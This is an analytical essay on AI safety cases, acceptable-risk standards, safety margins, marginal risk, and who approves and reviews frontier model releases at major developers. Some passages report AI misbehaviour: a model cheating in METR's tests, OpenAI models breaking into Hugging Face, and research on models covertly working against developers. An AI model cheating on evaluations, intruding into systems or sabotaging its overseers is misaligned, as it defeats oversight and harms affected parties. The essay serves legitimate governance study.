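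A related worry is false assurance. A case that deals with each hazard is very valuable when engineers understand the hazards well, but when they don't, a tidy diagram can give the impression that someone has considered everything. This worry applies most to Claim 7 of Anthropic's argument, because the other claims could all be true and the model could still be dangerous through a ninth pathway.

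Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain instead that AI developers have adopted the safety case while neglecting much of the established practice behind it. Much of the safety case for an aircraft engine consists of design decisions, but an AI developer who writes the case after training, mostly from test results, can report few of these. Barrett and colleagues make nearly the same point in their third counter-case.

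Defenders reply that the alternative is usually an argument that nobody can inspect, and the reviews support this reply. METR could identify a missing assumption because Anthropic had listed the others, and Anthropic revised its report in response to some of METR's other criticisms. Outsiders with no special access could challenge Google DeepMind's claim about human oversight because the company had written it down. Thezvi, who was sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports at first, now values them for disclosing alarming information that the company could have kept to itself. Harsh reviews may discourage developers from publishing, which Barrett and colleagues mention as a possible downside of their own work.

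On balance, defenders of safety cases have the better argument about whether to publish them, and critics have the better argument about how far to trust them. A safety case is a good way to find out what a developer is assuming, but it isn't strong evidence that the assumptions are true. OpenAI seems to accept this, since in September 2026 it called for written safety arguments but described rigorous ones as a goal it had not reached.

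Outside review is also slow. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for a single round, and they had no reply from the developer to consider. If a company releases a new model every few months, a review that begins at release may finish when the next model is nearly ready.

METR objected that Anthropic never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues likewise wanted Google DeepMind to state what behaviour would make its case invalid, particularly because the company is working to give its models some of the abilities that the case assumes they lack. Writing down such criteria would take little work, and a developer that did so before testing would find it harder to explain away a bad result.

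## How much risk is acceptable

A safety case can show that a model will add less than $10 million in harm a year, but not that $10 million is an acceptable amount. Someone has to choose that limit or another criterion, and that choice can determine whether the developer releases the model. Risk management standards call for making this choice during planning. A developer that waits until the results are in can pick a criterion that those results already meet.

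### Five kinds of standard

Most AI developers use capability thresholds. To apply one, a developer needs to know what its model can do, but not how many people would misuse the ability or how much damage they would cause. Capability thresholds are therefore easier to apply than the alternatives, but they are a proxy for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that they often neglect outside factors such as who is currently trying to attack whom. When a model crosses a threshold, Meta may withhold it or stop developing it, while OpenAI strengthens its safeguards.

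A numerical risk limit specifies how much harm is tolerable and how often. Applying one requires estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be with safeguards in place. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants use such limits, but AI developers rarely do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, contains only part of such a limit. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but it gives no probability at which such a risk becomes unacceptable.

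A third standard requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company must adopt every available safety measure unless the cost is out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. It therefore needs to know what measures exist, what they cost and how much each would help, but it doesn't need a precise figure for the total risk. This is an advantage in a field where comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of the total. But ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous product can satisfy it if no affordable safeguard exists. Regulators usually combine it with such a limit for this reason.

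Under a cost-benefit rule, a release is acceptable if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, so the developer has to estimate both in comparable units. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic weighs risks and benefits in its Risk Reports.

Finally, a developer can consider only the risk its model adds to what already exists. It then needs to understand both the baseline and its own model. European transport regulation has a rule of this kind, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, the world before a certain date, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

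Nobody has settled which standard suits AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) found that thresholds vary between companies' frameworks. Schuett, Choi and colleagues write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

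The best-known numerical limits come from regulators. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Risks between those levels must be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle).

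Since testing alone can't confirm such a low rate, engineers calculate it from failure rates they can measure. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A few thousand hours of operation are enough to measure the one-in-1,000 rate. But the calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, and one botched repair could disable all three.

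Accident records then help to check the calculation. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. At one failure per billion hours, the fleet should have one catastrophic failure about every 333 years on average. Two such failures in ten years would be strong evidence of a miscalculation, but ten years without one would do very little to confirm the rate.

AI developers have neither comparable failure rates for the parts of their systems nor a long record of accidents. A filter's failure rate can change overnight when someone publishes a jailbreak. The OECD post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (not the paper of the same title by Koessler and colleagues) summarises a discussion at the Paris AI summit between AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants said precise limits are hard to set because incident data is scarce,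 the systems change fast and they have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

A regulator can set a risk limit before anyone can properly check whether companies meet it, and the limit may encourage people to collect the data needed to check. But until they have that data, a company can claim to meet almost any limit.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

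Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first define how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and base most of their decisions on those thresholds. They argue that risk limits are more principled than capability thresholds, because they are defined directly by what people want to avoid, but are harder to evaluate reliably. They suggest that risk limits could play a more direct role if risk estimates improve, and that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

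In the worked example of this conversion, criminals without the model make 200 attempts a year and 1% succeed, with each success costing $10 million. A limit of $10 million in added harm therefore allows one extra success a year. If the number of attempts stays at 200, the model reaches the limit when it raises the success rate to 1.5%. The developer would set its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to that rate, and a model above the threshold would need safeguards. If the developer expects the model to attract more criminals and raise the number of attempts to 240, the threshold has to be lower, at the test result that corresponds to a 1.25% success rate.

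That calculation still has all the uncertainty of the risk model. But the developer does it before there is a particular release to decide on, and anyone who disagrees with the threshold can see which assumption to challenge. The assumptions are much harder to identify and challenge when a threshold is defined only as "significant help".

Participants in Paris raised two difficulties that this approach does not remove. First, translating between a level of risk and a level of capability is hard, and different methods have produced different thresholds. Second, any limit contains a value judgement, because no experiment can show that the right limit is $10 million rather than $20 million, and a precise-looking number can hide that judgement.

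European rules have since moved towards explicit limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares companies' policies with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the Code agree to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, and to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

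### The same evidence under four rules

A developer with a clear limit still has to decide how to compare an uncertain estimate with it. In the worked example, the added harm is $7 million a year if the safeguards are strong (80% likely) and $35 million if they are weak (20% likely). The average is (0.8 × 7) + (0.2 × 35), or $12.6 million, which is above the $10 million limit but below the $15 million in benefits the release would bring.

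| Rule | Figure to compare | Result | Confidence in strong safeguards needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely harm is below $10 million | $7 million | Pass | More than 50% |
| The average harm is below the $15 million benefit | $12.6 million | Pass | About 71% |
| The average harm is below $10 million | $12.6 million | Fail | About 89% |
| The chance of exceeding $10 million is at most 5% | 20% | Fail | 95% |

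The rows differ only in how sure the developer must be that its safeguards work; the model and the tests are the same in each. The developer is 80% sure, which is enough for two of the rules. A further test that raised its confidence to 90% would satisfy the third rule but not the fourth.

The first rule is the hardest to defend. It leaves out the one-in-five chance of $35 million in harm, and its result would be the same if the bad case were $35 billion. Developers apply this rule, perhaps without noticing, whenever they compare a single best estimate with their limit. Using averages is reasonable for recurring losses that society can absorb, such as ordinary fraud. For irreversible harm, a rule about the chance of exceeding the limit makes more sense, although it must also account for how bad the excess could be.

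Under ALARP, the developer would use the same evidence to compare the cost of further safeguards with the harm they would prevent. Suppose identity checks would cost $1 million a year and halve the harm whether the existing safeguards are strong or weak. The checks would prevent $6.3 million in harm on average, so the developer would have to adopt them. Average harm would then fall to $6.3 million, which is within the limit. The release would still fail the 5% rule, because there would still be a 20% chance that the existing safeguards are weak, in which case the harm would be $17.5 million.

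Cost-benefit rules compare total benefits with total harms, regardless of who receives them. The $15 million may go to the developer and its customers, while the victims of the attacks bear the harm. The rules also set no upper limit on harm, so they could justify almost any number of attacks if the model were profitable enough. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and to harms that can't be given a monetary value.

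### Safety margins

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the measured risk and the limit. The EU Code requires one, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for three problems. The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. The safeguards may also work less well than expected, because somebody gets around them or they are switched off. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, a software flag disabled the filters for eleven months.

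In the worked example, the unguarded model adds $70 million of harm a year, so the safeguards must stop about 86% of the criminals to meet a $10 million limit exactly. A developer that wanted room for its estimate to be wrong by a factor of two would aim for $5 million, which requires stopping 93%. For a factor of five, it would aim for $2 million and need to stop 97%. Errors of that size are realistic. OpenAI had plenty of data for its forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour, but most were accurate only to within a factor of two to five.

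Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often apply their thresholds without safety margins. OpenAI does describe a margin. It regards the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating the model, but OpenAI does not state the size of the margin in its framework, so an outsider can't tell whether it was large enough.

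A numerical safety margin doesn't help if nobody can measure it. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

### Adding up unlike risks

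Limits usually apply to one risk at a time. If a developer sets a limit of $10 million in added harm for each of five threats, a model that adds $9 million in harm from each is within every limit but adds $45 million in total. Judging whether that is acceptable requires a limit on the total, which developers' safety frameworks often omit or leave implicit.

When all the harms are financial, the developer can add them up. Other harms must first be converted to a common unit, and the conversion rate can determine which model looks safer. Suppose one model would add $30 million in fraud and one death a year, and another would add $10 million in fraud and four deaths. If the developer values a life at $5 million, the totals are $35 million and $30 million, and the second model looks safer. At $10 million a life, the totals are $40 million and $50 million, and the first looks safer. Lost privacy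 and weaker trust in elections are even harder to convert to dollars.

Adding up the risks also leaves out how they are connected. Suppose each of the five threats has a 20% chance of exceeding its limit. If they are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will exceed its limit, but almost no chance that all five will. If they all depend on the same filter, there is a 20% chance that all five will exceed their limits together. The average harm is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous if society can cope with one emergency but not five at once.

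Established risk management has methods for combining risks, from weighted sums to models of how the risks interact. It also holds that a new danger may be acceptable if the same system reduces another danger by at least as much. An AI developer could use this principle to argue that a model's help to network defenders offsets its help to attackers, although a hospital that is attacked may not have used the model for defence. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether these methods work for frontier AI, and they list as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For catastrophic risks, the safer answer seems to be yes, since a low risk of fraud does nothing for the victims of a pandemic. That answer doesn't settle whether a model with many moderate risks is acceptable.

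### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, covers four threats and describes each risk in words. It rates the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of weapon as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The overall assessment says that the risk from each threat is low, but does not combine the ratings. It adds the caveat that the effects of speeding up AI progress are difficult to analyse.

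Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment of AI to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The determination takes one short paragraph and does not quantify the risks or the benefits. The benefits described earlier in the report include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, software connectors that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other companies have adopted, and advice to policymakers.

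Words like "low" are hard to weigh against benefits when the possible harm is very large. Anthropic's threat model for new weapons involves damage far beyond that of COVID-19. If such an attack would kill 20 million people, a one-in-10,000 chance each year means 2,000 expected deaths a year. Someone could reasonably call that probability low and still find the risk unacceptable.

The main benefit Anthropic claims is that it remains able to do useful things as a leading AI company. That may well be true, but it is a reason for the company to exist, and it would justify nearly any release that kept the company competitive. For a release decision, the relevant benefit is what the world would lose if Anthropic delayed that particular model or restricted who could use it. Anthropic says that the section on benefits may need to be a larger part of its case if risks rise, but a general account of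 the company's good works would not be enough then.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The figures in the worked example include only the harm the model adds to what criminals would cause without it. The dispute over marginal risk is about whether the baseline should also include other companies' models.

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, and a criminal needs only one of them. Together the models add $70 million in harm a year. If either developer withdrew its model, criminals would use the other one, so neither model adds harm beyond what the other already makes possible. Both models therefore meet the $10 million limit, even though the $70 million in harm continues. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning about this "boiling frog" effect, in which risk rises across the industry but no single comparison shows the increase.

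Anthropic's Risk Reports guard against this by also describing absolute risk, defined as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. By that measure, either developer in the example would have to report $70 million.

There is still a good argument for considering marginal risk. If a rival's model has no safeguards and a careful developer's model does, withdrawing the model with safeguards prevents little crime and sends honest users to the rival. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument, about the least careful developers setting the pace. In its February 2026 policy, it relied on that argument to drop its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did.

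Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests put models in a "zone of ambiguity" where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Governments had been slow to act. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels of capability. For example, RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

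GovAI gives arguments on both sides. Under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate protection would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious. A company that admits the risk is too high but releases the model anyway would not have the same effect. Companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

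However, the old promise was weaker than many people believed. Since 2024 it had contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. It also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The GovAI researchers at first disliked the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

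The new policy puts conditions on the argument. If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk across the industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish four things:

- what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

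The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic kept these conditions when it later revised the policy.

Anthropic has also made two commitments to do more if competitors are ahead on safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable, highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own model until it at least matches them. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay its model. In April 2026, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

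These conditions are useful, but they take effect only if Anthropic itself judges the industry's absolute risk to be high, and in February it rated the risks from its own systems as low. The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about those competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

The critics are right that a low marginal risk doesn't mean the total risk is acceptable. Marginal risk is still useful for judging what difference one company's decision makes, but only if the claim about competitors is true. When Anthropic changed its policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. A developer that uses the argument to justify a particular release can test part of it by running the same uplift trials and red-teaming on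 rivals' public models as on its own. If rivals' models give attackers much less help, or refuse them more often, the argument fails because the release adds real risk.

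## Who decides and who checks

At the leading companies, the people who apply the developer's standard of acceptable risk are mostly executives of the business that wants to sell the model. Written procedures determine who else sees the assessment before the decision, who can object, and who finds out only later.

### Inside Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then collects comments from other staff, and usually from trusted outsiders too. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

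The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards and receive the report and the internal comments. The policy requires their explicit approval only when the case for release relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise, the board could stop a release by replacing the chief executive, but that would be a drastic step.

Anthropic's wording on internal challenge has become weaker. The February 2026 version required "separate internal reviewers" to provide comprehensive feedback, while the July version only requires the company to solicit it. Anthropic described its April revision, which partly covered how it uses this feedback, as mostly a clarification, and the same people may still be reviewing. But a company could meet the new requirement by asking for feedback and receiving very little.

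The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. To offset giving one person so much power, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and choose among several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets an update on all reports of violations every quarter.

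At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and they can object if they think the public version omits something important. Until July, everyone with regular clearance saw the full text. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

The officer approves many decisions between Risk Reports, based on the company's existing risk assessments. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between two reports, it has to explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This review should help the company learn from its mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent them.

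### Inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. An appendix to the framework gives the chief executive, or someone they designate, the final decision on whether to release a model and accept any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision, whereas the advisory group can only object. Kolter's testimony that the committee has twice asked for a delay suggests that its oversight is more than a formality.

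The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 also requires OpenAI to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group contributes to this record, and outside experts do so only "as available and appropriate". For models offered in the European Union, the board of the company's Irish subsidiary has its own oversight role.

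OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its work on catastrophic risks to other groups, according to a machine-written summary of press coverage, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The May framework still lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still classifying models under that framework in September. The formal chain of approval seems to have survived, but it is less clear who now prepares the evidence for the people at the top of it.

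Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can be launched externally only if the company's governance bodies find its safety case adequate. The same version extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams review the assessment results, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Management makes the decision at both companies, as it does at Anthropic and OpenAI.

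### What outside graders can score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies, with a separate criterion for go/no-go protocols. That criterion falls under risk governance, one of the four dimensions they graded, which also covers who is responsible for each risk and whether anyone audits the process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion from any of the twelve policies would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from competitors, but roughly half of what the graders looked for would still be missing.

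The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than approval procedures. A panel of independent experts grades each company using public evidence and the company's survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's governance framework.

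A company may do more than its written policy promises, but its practice can also get worse without affecting its score. If OpenAI lost most of its experienced risk assessors, its score would stay the same until somebody rewrote the framework. Under a criterion for go/no-go protocols, a company gets credit for writing down who decides, whether or not those people have ever decided against a release.

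### What outside reviewers may see and publish

An outside reviewer can examine the evidence behind the documents, but only as far as the developer allows. The terms of access vary widely, even between reviews of the same company.

Under Anthropic's rules for a full external review of a Risk Report, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and everyone above them must have no financial interest in the company. Those people must also have no close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy doesn't forbid a fee, but Anthropic is supposed to avoid reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review itself.

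The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, any key claims they dispute, and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are generous, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the section on automated research.

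The rules have weaknesses in coverage and timing. A full review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version also omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does, when executives have normally already approved it. They then have 30 days to respond, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board sees the report. Thirty days may also be too short, since METR's review of automated research began in March and was published in May.

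Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety claims. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The summary still included the unwelcome finding that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. But readers can't know what the summary would have contained without the approval requirement.

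For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which confidential details it could disclose in the public report. METR assesses a whole company at intervals that aren't tied to any release, so the exercise can catch dangers from internal use that a test just before launch would miss, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model should be released.

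### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire analyses models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks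 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the thezvi blog, that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, so Goodfire's findings should count for less as an independent check, however useful they are to OpenAI.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to work at OpenAI's offices. They can examine several models, including at least one that is internal only, as well as selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents. They take no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

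Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can take a dispute there directly. For a release decision, this may matter more than publication, because the board has the authority to act.

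Apollo Research has more time and people. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

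| Review | What reviewers see | Limits on publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's full external review | The Risk Report, almost unredacted | No confidential information | 30 days, normally after executives approve |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning, answers to questions | OpenAI approves the summary | Before release |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Several models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks |
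| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, some staff | Redactions; staff statements need confirmation | Four months |

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees matter because they point out what assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors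 over time.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right about the promise. The work still has value, because raw reasoning and training records are much better evidence than a finished model behind an interface, and the assessors' right to disclose what OpenAI refused to give them makes it harder for the company to obstruct them quietly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had sensibly warned that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. By early December nobody could judge that influence, because Transluce was only just starting and none of the pilots had produced a final report.

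*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that a safety argument doesn't hold, because publishing that gives attackers nothing to use.

### What the law requires before release

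Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly required developers to explain their decisions. None of the laws discussed here requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving an authority control over release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, while the Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which Meta declined to do in 2025. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The report must justify proceeding by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margins the company applied, and what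 would make the reasoning fail. It must also describe how the company reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The company must also keep this report current. OpenAI has committed to updating its report if something, such as further training or a serious incident, materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk. It checks every six months whether an update is due, but doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

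The AI Office doesn't approve the report before launch. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that don't comply. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Commission can use these powers to stop a release in Europe, but it has to find the problem first, and by then the model may already be in use.

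California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

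That last provision gives some legal force to promises that look voluntary. In its governance framework, which it wrote partly to meet this law, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it could face a penalty if it deployed one anyway. But OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable and can revise the framework, as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model.

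New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped this ban and set a start date of 1 January 2027.

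Government testers in the US and UK can examine models before release, and AISI did so with Claude Mythos 5.2. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes its testing with both countries' institutes as a collaboration that informs its model reviews. Neither institute has a role in the approval process that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. Under those processes, an executive decides whether to release the model. A bad test result might persuade the executive to wait, and publishing it might embarrass one who released the model anyway.

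### Judging one's own product

The objection to all this is that developers are judging a product they want to sell. In the worked example, release brings $15 million a year in benefits, and without safeguards the model adds $70 million in harm. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit and the courts make it pay for a tenth of the harm. It would then earn $8 million a year by releasing the model without safeguards, while the victims bore the other $63 million. This incentive can affect decisions even when everyone is honest, because an executive can sincerely settle on the more profitable interpretation of ambiguous evidence, and the evidence is ambiguous for most of the claims in Anthropic's Risk Reports.

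Developers can reply that outsiders don't know enough to judge a model on their own, and past outside reviews largely support this. To review Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had to ask the company for much more information than the report contained. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell what the company had used it for. People who trained a model also know where its tests are weak. An outside body that decided without their help would probably approve some dangerous models and hold back some harmless ones.

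Outsiders also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it refuses payment. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI for a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms the two have not yet finalised.

The argument about knowledge is a reason to give outsiders better access, but it doesn't show that the company should make the final decision. The developer could supply the evidence and the argument while someone else decides whether they are good enough. Anthropic itself took this view in February, writing that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry was probably for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. It suggested that auditors or standards bodies might do this by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system. Such an auditor would have to see the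 assessment before executives approved it, which Anthropic's rules for external review do not yet require.

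## Release decisions from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough about several of their release decisions for outsiders to follow them from the original question to what happened afterwards. Each time, executives had to decide without conclusive evidence, and later events often changed the company's view of the risk.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In spring 2025 Anthropic had to decide how strongly to protect Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. It had released all its earlier models under Level 2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the weights from opportunistic theft. Level 3 protections had to withstand sophisticated attackers other than those working for a state. The policy required Level 3 for any model that had crossed the weapons threshold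 or that Anthropic could not yet place safely below it.

The evidence was worrying but inconclusive. Neither the virology tasks nor the planning trial could rule out the danger, but the experts who questioned the model found critical errors in its answers.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under Level 3 protections, though it wrote at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. When it released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged Level 2 adequate but thought that a model in the near future might need more. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started preparing. Adopting Level 3 early gave it time to find faults in the protections before it depended on them.

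The new filters targeted universal jailbreaks that would give an attacker extended, multi-step help with a weapon. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular requests. A patient attacker could in principle collect answers one jailbreak at a time, although the extra work would put many people off.

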